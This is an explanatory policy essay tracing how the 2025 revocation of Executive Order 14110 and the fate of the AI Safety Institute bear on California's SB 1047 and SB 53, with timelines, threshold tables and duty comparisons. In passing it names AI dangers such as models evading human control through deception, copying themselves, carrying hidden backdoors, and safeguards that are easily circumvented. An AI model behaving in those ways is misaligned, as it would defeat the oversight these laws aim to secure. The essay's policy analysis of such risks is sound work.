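# How the 2025 revocation of the federal AI executive order changed California's case for SB 53

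## What were the federal AI order, the AI Safety Institute, SB 1047 and SB 53?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order directed the federal government to collect safety information from the companies training the largest AI models. For much of the same period, Californians were debating a state law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, after opponents had complained, among other things, that it duplicated federal work. He signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. By then the federal order was gone, and supporters of a state law could say that the federal government had left a gap.

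### Frontier models and training compute

The order and both bills were aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) treats frontier models as a subset of foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computing to build and can serve many purposes, from coding to scientific analysis. Its March 2025 examples included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, which newer models have since overtaken.

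Lawmakers cannot easily measure which models are "most capable", so they use training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. The federal order (provisionally) and both California bills set the figure at 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses one-tenth of that. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), progress in AI has come mostly from spending more resources on training, so the models at the frontier are generally the ones that took the most computing to train.

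Compute also has the practical advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the law will apply. A developer can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model exists, or count its users until it is on the market. Bommasani and colleagues add that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that data center operators may be able to check a developer's figure.

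Training compute is still a rough proxy. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. It is also a weak indicator of risk, because it leaves out how a model is released and what people do with it. And developers now spend a growing share of their computing on running models that reason at length before answering, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that a compute threshold may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply, and that lawmakers should not use it alone. Both California bills paired it with a financial test. SB 1047 used the cost of training, and SB 53 uses the developer's revenue to limit who faces its heavier duties.

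### Executive orders and the AI Safety Institute

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress and can take effect as soon as the president signs it, so the Biden administration could act in 2023 even though Congress had passed no general law on AI. An order cannot create new legal power, so the president must rely on authority from the Constitution or an existing statute. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, pointed out that the reporting duties in Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to secure the nation's defense. In the order's text (Federal Register, 2023), the president instructed the Secretary of Commerce to use the Act to require reports from companies within 90 days.

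A president can revoke an executive order as quickly as issue one, by signing another order, whereas repealing a statute requires majorities in both houses of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". A revocation is not necessarily final. Some tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, resemble tasks from the 2023 order, although the newer order's oversight of advanced models is voluntary.

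The AI Safety Institute was an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards laboratory. The 2023 order told NIST to write guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming, a kind of testing in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Institute wrote such guidance and tested some models before their release, but it could not license or block a model. It continued to operate after the order was revoked, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The revocation therefore did not end all federal work on frontier models.

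### The two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some models made by training those further. Before training began, a developer would have needed protections against theft and misuse, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 72 hours,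 and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. A new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the regulations. Penalties for a violation that caused death, injury or property damage could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. Developers would also have had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute.

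Newsom, a Democrat like Wiener, objected mainly that the bill judged models by their size and ignored where people used them. On the day of the veto, his office announced in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) that three experts would help the state develop a different approach: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist who heads UC Berkeley's computing and data science college. They went on to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier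 AI Policy*, that June. The report set out principles for lawmakers and took no position on any particular bill.

In his angry reply to the veto, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and blamed the paralysis of Congress. Executive Order 14110 was still in force at the time, so the complaint that Washington was failing to regulate AI predates the order's revocation. Its appearance in 2025 therefore does not by itself show that the revocation had any effect.

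Wiener introduced his second bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 7 January 2025. It was then a single sentence declaring an intent to set safeguards for frontier models, possibly drawing on the working group's findings. The enacted version, Chapter 138 of that year's statutes, is sixteen pages long, and most of its duties concern disclosure. Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who report dangers and sets penalties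 for large developers of up to $1 million per violation. It has no shutdown requirement, compulsory audit or ban on releasing a risky model. It also allows OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) that the law adopts key elements of the working group's report.

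### How a bill moves through the Legislature

A California bill starts in its author's house, either the Senate or the Assembly, and goes first to one or more policy committees. If it would cost the state money, it then goes to the Appropriations Committee, which can place it on the suspense file, a list of costly bills that the committee considers together later, before deciding whether to let it through. The full house then votes, and the other house repeats the process. If the second house amends the bill, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes it.

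SB 1047 took this ordinary route. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) was the staff paper for a hearing on 2 April 2024. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), Senate Appropriations voted 7–0 on 6 May to put the bill on its suspense file, then sent it to the full Senate ten days later.

Committee analyses, which staff write for each hearing, are the main evidence for what people argued at the time. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 53, for a hearing on 11 September 2025, is 29 pages long. It goes through the bill provision by provision, summarizes existing law, and prints a statement from Wiener on why the bill was needed. It then gives the staff's commentary and long extracts from two letters, one from Anthropic supporting the bill and a joint one from three business groups that opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. It ends with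 a list of the organizations that had registered a position.

These papers are close to a record of the arguments legislators had before them when they voted. Each has a date and refers to a particular version of the bill, so a reader can check whether an argument appeared before or after 20 January 2025. A sponsor's interview a year later is much weaker evidence of when an argument appeared. The analyses also quote both sides.

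Committee analyses have limits. Staff choose which letters to quote and how much of each, so an argument missing from an analysis may still have been made elsewhere. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had gone into print only the week before. Staff also make mistakes. The same analysis describes SB 1047's threshold in operations "per second", which is a speed, but both bills use the total number of operations over the whole of training. The analyses also can't show why a given member voted yes.

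### Timeline

Wiener introduced SB 53 thirteen days before Trump revoked the federal order, so any claim that the revocation influenced California has to fit that sequence. The dates and votes below come from Bustamante for SB 1047, and from the bill-tracking services FastDemocracy, in *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and LegiScan, in *CA SB53* (2025), for SB 53. The last federal entry is Executive Order 14365, dated 11 December 2025 in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order raised the prospect of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law.

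| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes SB 1047, 32–1 |
| 15 August 2024 | Wiener amends SB 1047 substantially after advice from industry |
| 28–29 August 2024 | The Assembly passes SB 1047, 48–16, and the Senate accepts the changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and turns to Li, Cuéllar and Chayes |
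| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 as a statement of intent |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 18 March 2025 | The working group publishes its draft report |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes SB 53, 37–0 |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI; the working group publishes its final report on 17 June |
| 5 September 2025 | Amendments narrow SB 53 |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, and the Senate accepts the changes, 29–8 |
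| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which tells a federal agency to consider an AI disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

Opponents of SB 1047 argued in 2024 that a state law on frontier AI would repeat, get ahead of or conflict with safety work the federal government already had under way (the duplication objection). Newsom's office argued for SB 53 in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that a state should regulate frontier AI because the federal government does not (the federal-gap argument).

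## What did the federal order require of AI developers, and what ended in 2025?

Both arguments depend on how much the federal government was doing about frontier AI. Executive Order 14110 filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but its reporting requirements for AI developers took up only about one page. The Commerce Department sent out a single confidential survey under those requirements. It was still working on a rule for regular reports a few months before Trump revoked the order.

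### Who had to report, and on what

Section 4.2 of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), sets out AI developers' duties. It instructs the Secretary of Commerce, so a company had no duty under it until the Commerce Department made a request.

Most of the duties fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software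 flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards intended to block dangerous uses.

These companies had to tell the government about their training runs, including planned ones, and the physical and digital security protecting those runs. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected the weights. Weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer. The companies also had to report the results of red-team tests and any steps they had taken to make the model safer.

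NIST had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on how to run such tests. In the meantime, companies had to report any testing they had done on four dangers: helping non-state actors get biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model copying or spreading itself. Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not require them to run any tests.

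The order separately required any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. This applied even to owners that trained no models.

Commerce was supposed to decide which models and clusters were large enough to be covered, and to update the thresholds as needed. The order set provisional thresholds for use until Commerce set its own. In September 2024, Commerce proposed adjusting the provisional thresholds slightly in a Federal Register notice (2024).

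| What triggered a report | The order's provisional threshold | Commerce's 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Training a general model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Having a computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second |

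The threshold for models trained on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, was a thousand times lower, presumably because even a small specialized model could help someone design a pathogen.

A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for general models, in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real clusters run well below that speed, so training would take longer. But the duty to report clusters was clearly aimed at machines that could produce a reportable model within weeks or months, and it would have shown the government where such models could come from.

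Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose regulations making American cloud companies report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could be used for malicious hacking. These provisions relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and concerned the cloud companies' customers more than American AI developers.

### The survey of January 2024

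The federal order based its reporting requirements for developers and cluster owners on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated that power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls.

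BIS sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, discussed the plan at a Stanford event, and the law firm Akin Gump summarized her remarks in *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The survey was meant to give the government key information about some of the most sensitive projects inside AI companies, which would also have to report their safety testing.

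Developers seem to have been required to report only once, in response to the January survey, and Commerce had apparently not yet set up a routine for further reports. When BIS described in September what it had collected under section 4.2, it mentioned only that survey. The law firm Mayer Brown likewise described the September notice as a proposal "to create" a mandatory reporting requirement. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), published three days after the survey went out, had suggested a continuing duty by saying that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share" vital information with Commerce.

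Outsiders can't easily judge how much the government learned, because the Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish companies' answers unless the president decides that withholding them would be contrary to the national defense. In its September notice, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and acknowledged that the compute threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". So in 2024 the requirement to report on models mostly covered companies' plans.

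### The proposed quarterly reports

The September 2024 proposal would have turned the single survey into a permanent system. BIS released it on 9 September and took comments until 11 October. According to the Federal Register notice, it would have worked like this:

1. Four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months.
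2. BIS would then send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
3. If a notification or answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. If BIS merely wanted something clarified, the company would have seven days.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

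Companies that had fully answered the January survey would have had to report only what had changed since then.

The questions would have covered the same subjects as the order: training and its security, custody of the model weights, and red-team results. BIS added a category for any other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raised national security concerns. The notice attributes this category to the order, but the order's list doesn't contain it. The addition would have given BIS considerable freedom to ask about subjects the order didn't list.

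BIS justified this on grounds of military supply. The armed forces and their contractors would want to build AI models into equipment, so the government needed to know which companies were making such models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to make weapons. These reasons are narrower than the general case for AI safety, probably because the Defense Production Act allows the government to collect information for national defense but not for consumer protection.

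The burden would have been modest for companies of this size. BIS estimated 5,000 hours of work a year across all the new respondents. If there were 15, each would have spent about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. About nine weeks later, Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out. Neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal notice seems to have appeared since. American developers have therefore never had a regular duty to report to the federal government under this rule, though they might well have had one by the end of 2025 if the order had stood.

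### What the order never required

Developers submitted their section 4.2 reports to the federal government in confidence. The section did not require them to publish anything, and the public, outside researchers and state officials had no right to see the reports.

Section 4.2 also didn't require developers to write a safety plan, whereas SB 53 now requires them to write one, publish it and follow it. Companies had to describe the measures they had taken "to meet safety objectives", but the section didn't define those objectives. It didn't list accidents or near misses among the things to report.

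The order did not limit the release of models. It required no license or waiting period, and it did not make developers hold back a model above a certain level of danger, a rule that was central to SB 1047. If a company's tests had shown that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Section 4.2 would have required the company to tell the government but left it free to release the model.

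The reports could still have been valuable. Under the proposed rule, officials would have learned of large training runs up to six months ahead, and of dangerous test results that a company might have preferred to keep private. They could then have warned other agencies or used their powers under other laws. But the reports' value depended entirely on what officials did with the information, because nobody else would have had it.

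### The two orders of January 2025

Executive Order 14110 was one of more than 70 Biden-era orders and memoranda that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. In the opening section of the revoking order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump criticizes diversity programs, border policy and climate policy but gives no specific reason for revoking the AI order.

The revocation cancelled Biden's instructions to the agencies but did not automatically undo the actions they had already taken. Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, two White House bodies, to review the actions taken under all the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

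A second order followed on 23 January. Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It required three senior advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might hinder that policy (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those measures, as far as the law allowed. Until those changes took effect, they had to grant companies every available exemption.

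The order also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda it had issued to federal agencies, and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan. It created no replacement for the reporting duties.

People sometimes confuse the two January orders, and Trump has done so too. In the December 2025 order on state AI laws, as printed in the Federal Register, he says he revoked his predecessor's policy "pursuant to" the order of 23 January. He had revoked Biden's order three days earlier, and the order of 23 January, which dealt with the aftermath, refers to it as already revoked.

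### What ended, what lapsed and what survived

The revocation affected different federal measures in quite different ways.

| Federal measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| The instruction to Commerce to require reports from developers and cluster owners | Ended at once, on 20 January 2025 |
| The instruction to Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date | Ended at once |
| Updates to the answers companies gave in January 2024 | Lapsed, because no order now told Commerce to ask for them |
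| The rule for quarterly reports | Never in force; it remained a proposal |
| Reports by cloud companies on foreign customers who train large models | Never in force; Commerce had proposed a rule in January 2024 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Survived |
| Voluntary testing of models by the AI Safety Institute | Survived, and later grew |
| The power to demand information under the Defense Production Act | Survived, because Congress had granted it by statute |

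NIST's framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for managing AI risks, survived because it never depended on Biden's order. The order lists the framework among steps the administration had already taken and directs NIST to write a companion guide to it for generative AI.

The testing survived because it rested on voluntary agreements with companies. Two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't provide for public reporting of the tests and didn't include every frontier company.

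Trump's revocation ended the federal policy of surveying AI developers but left the legal power to survey them in place. BIS drew that power from the Defense Production Act and an older delegation of the president's powers, and the revocation changed neither. Commerce could have sent developers another mandatory survey in 2025 if the administration had wanted one.

A California legislator in 2025 could therefore truthfully say that a federal reporting duty had disappeared, but would have been exaggerating to say the same of a working system of federal oversight, because most of that system was still being planned. The larger loss was the quarterly federal reporting that developers, before 20 January, could expect to begin fairly soon.

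### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Neither of the January orders mentions the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". That description did not fit the institute well, because its guidance had always been voluntary.

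The tasks listed in the same statement look more like the Institute's earlier work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, test models for abilities that might threaten national security, and help write voluntary standards. It would stay within NIST. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw this as a continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name.

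That is largely right about the testing, but the purpose changed. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. Biden's order had also named the danger that a model might evade human control. Lutnick's list doesn't include that danger, except perhaps in a reference to covert, malicious behavior in foreign adversaries' AI systems. CAISI also took on more competitive work, comparing American and foreign systems, looking for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift of this kind in federal policy, from AI safety, meaning making models behave as people intend, to AI security, meaning protection from threats such as cyberattacks.

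### The federal center in 2026

The federal government has become more active in voluntary testing since California's legislators voted on SB 53 in September 2025. This can't have influenced their vote, but it bears on whether the federal gap has lasted. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that remained unreleased. CAISI had also published an evaluation of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May.

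CAISI was doing this with very little money and no law establishing it. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, told a House committee that the center would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who was sponsoring a bill to establish it in statute, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. It gets $10 million. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts that at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

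The leadership has also been unstable. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher as director in April 2026 and then changed its mind. According to the Associated Press, that director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months.

Meanwhile, other agencies took on work in the center's area. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners such as infrastructure companies. The government was to decide which models were covered by testing their hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. According to the Congressional Research Service's list of tasks, the National Security Agency leads the work on the benchmark and early access,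 and NIST isn't among the agencies named for that work. NIST is listed for a related scheme under which companies would voluntarily disclose their models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report, published a week after the order, that the White House was reining in CAISI as national security concerns grew.

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers and state officials could not simply look up what the federal government expected of a frontier model.

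The federal government also intervened much more forcefully in June 2026, when Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to the takedown of its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as in effect a licensing regime that could eventually reach other labs. The government thus went further against one company than Executive Order 14110 would have allowed, using powers it already had, so it did not simply retreat from overseeing AI. But export controls on a single company don't establish what other developers must test for or report, and they give the public no information about the risks.

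By November 2026 the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The center still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was filling in. It had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. In the report, carried by ABC News, critics of the arrangement fear that officials could soften or suppress awkward findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

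## Did SB 1047 duplicate federal work, as its opponents said?

SB 1047 would have repeated very little of what the federal government required of AI developers in August 2024. Executive Order 14110 made companies report on their models, whereas SB 1047 would have made them write safety plans, hire auditors and hold back models that were too dangerous. But the duplication objection was about more than repeated duties. Opponents made four claims, often in the same letter:

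1. The bill's duties overlapped with federal ones.
2. The bill was premature, because NIST had not finished the guidance that developers would need.
3. Washington was the proper level of government to regulate frontier AI.
4. One national rule would be better than many state rules.

These claims should be assessed separately, because a bill can be premature without duplicating anything, and the federal government might be the right regulator even if it has done nothing yet.

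### Overlapping duties

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made the overlap claim most plainly. In a letter dated 22 August (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024), it told Newsom that the bill's requirements were "premature, and would duplicate the federal efforts". It didn't say which requirements or which federal efforts it meant.

A day earlier, OpenAI (2024) had sent Wiener a longer list of federal activity, including Biden's order, several international declarations, bills in Congress, and the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had secured from AI companies in July 2023. OpenAI didn't match any of these to a provision of SB 1047. It said the order included "a series of voluntary commitments," but neither OpenAI nor the Chamber mentioned the compulsory reports under section 4.2 of the order, which were probably opponents'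 best evidence of overlap.

The table below compares the bill with federal work, a comparison missing from both letters. The state column follows the bill's final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The federal column shows the position as of August 2024, before Commerce proposed quarterly reporting.

| What SB 1047 would have required | Closest federal measure in August 2024 | Did they overlap? |
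|---|---|---|
| **Safety protocol:** write one before training, follow it, and publish a redacted copy | Companies had to report the safety measures they had taken; NIST offered voluntary guidance | In subject only |
| **Security:** protect the model against theft and misuse | Companies had to report how they protected their training runs and model weights | In subject only |
| **Testing:** assess before release whether the model could cause a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them | Companies had to report the results of any tests they ran; the AI Safety Institute was starting to test models by voluntary agreement | Partly |
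| **Shutdown:** be able to stop training and to switch off every copy under the developer's control | None | No |
| **Limit on release:** do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | No |
| **Audit:** hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 | None | No |
| **Incident report:** tell the Attorney General within 72 hours | None | No |
| **Customer checks:** operators of computing clusters identify customers who use enough computing to train a covered model | Commerce had proposed checks on cloud companies' foreign customers, but they were not in force | Not yet |
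| **Penalties:** up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute when a violation causes harm, and 30 percent for later violations | The order itself set none | No |

Section 4.2 relied on a power to collect information and covered what companies reported to the government, while SB 1047 dealt mostly with their conduct. A developer could have answered every question in Commerce's January 2024 survey without meeting any of the bill's main safety duties.

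The customer checks came closest to duplicating federal work. SB 1047 defined a computing cluster by the same figures as the order's provisional threshold. If Commerce had finished its rule, cloud companies might have had to collect similar details about their foreign customers for two governments. But the state's checks were broader. They also applied to American customers, covered each customer's business purpose and means of payment, and required the operator to be able to shut down the computers the customer was using.

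Developers might also have had to describe the same tests to both the federal government and California. SB 1047 would have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement to the Attorney General describing the company's testing. The bill did not let a federal report meet this requirement, and it made its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws. This would have meant some extra paperwork for companies spending more than $100 million to train a model.

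Wiener tried to keep the bill in line with federal work. It would have required the state agency to consider federal thresholds when updating its own, and to keep its audit rules consistent with guidance from NIST and the AI Safety Institute. Developers' duties would not have applied where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract or where federal law preempted them.

Supporters presented this closeness to federal policy as a strength. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the press release with which the Office of Senator Scott Wiener launched the bill in February 2024, promised to carry forward the work of a new federal consortium on AI safety and put its best practices into statute. It quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, as saying that the bill "picks up where the White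 House Executive Order on AI left off". In June, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) argued that the bill was not onerous because its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines, as well as procedures that developers already claimed to follow.

So the two sides more or less agreed that responsible companies were already supposed to be doing much of what the bill asked. Supporters wanted the bill to make it compulsory. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener complained that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". An opponent could fairly reply that turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty brings paperwork and the risk of being sued. But that objection is about the bill's burden on companies, and it would apply equally if the federal government had done nothing.

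In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, a group of industry and free-market organizations that opposed the bill warned that some of its mandates went further than the European Union's AI Act. This argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill duplicated federal work, because Executive Order 14110 was very unlikely to contain such mandates.

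### Unfinished guidance

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill's timing because of the state of the science. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that SB 1047 required companies to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST "which does not yet exist". She argued that the bill made developers liable for critical harms even though, without standardized tests, they couldn't confirm with confidence that a model might cause them.

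On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, the others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy". The Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association made the same point in a joint letter on 30 August, writing that the bill assumed there were standards for measuring the risks of frontier models when there were none (SIIA, 2024).

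If SB 1047 was premature because the federal guidance did not exist yet, it could not also have been duplicating that guidance. The Chamber's phrase "premature, and would duplicate" makes sense only if the Chamber meant future federal work.

Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, replied to the House members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, disputed two of their claims about the guidance, saying that the bill did not require anyone to follow it and that NIST had published some in July.

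Gandhi was right about the first, because the final text only required developers to "consider" guidance from NIST, the AI Safety Institute and other bodies. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have looked at the quality of its safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Compliance with NIST guidance wasn't a listed factor. Lofgren's description may have fit an earlier version better, since the committee's June analysis shows amendments deleting a defined category of "covered guidance" that had included NIST's.

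The second point was only partly right, because the AI Safety Institute's July guidance on the misuse of foundation models was still a draft. Opponents disagreed about its status. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), leading a coalition of business groups, told Newsom on 6 September that a later California bill might build on "the safety standards that were just released" by the Institute.

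The bill's timetable was also a problem. It required developers to start hiring auditors in January 2026 but gave the state until January 2027 to issue the rules for those audits. The rules had to be consistent with whatever guidance the federal agencies had produced. The first auditors could have spent a year checking companies against very general duties with no official method.

Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's director, later gave some support to Lofgren's view. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024), she told a conference in December that policymakers could not easily recommend safeguards when "we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't". She also said people could often get around AI companies' safeguards easily.

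The underlying disagreement was over whether a law can require reasonable care before anyone has agreed on the right tests. Gandhi thought it could, arguing that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. Courts apply that standard to new products, usually by asking what a sensible competitor would have done, and SB 1047 took much the same approach. But a developer would not have known in advance how much testing was enough. SIIA called this "perpetually uncertain liability", a reasonable worry given the size of the penalties.

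Of the four claims, the one that SB 1047 was premature had the most evidence behind it, but it was mainly about the science. The tests were immature, and neither Biden's order nor Trump's revocation of it changed that.

### Washington or Sacramento

OpenAI mainly argued that frontier AI is a matter of national security. It wrote that the federal government could best manage the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because federal agencies had the expertise and could deal with other countries. In its view, states could still legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

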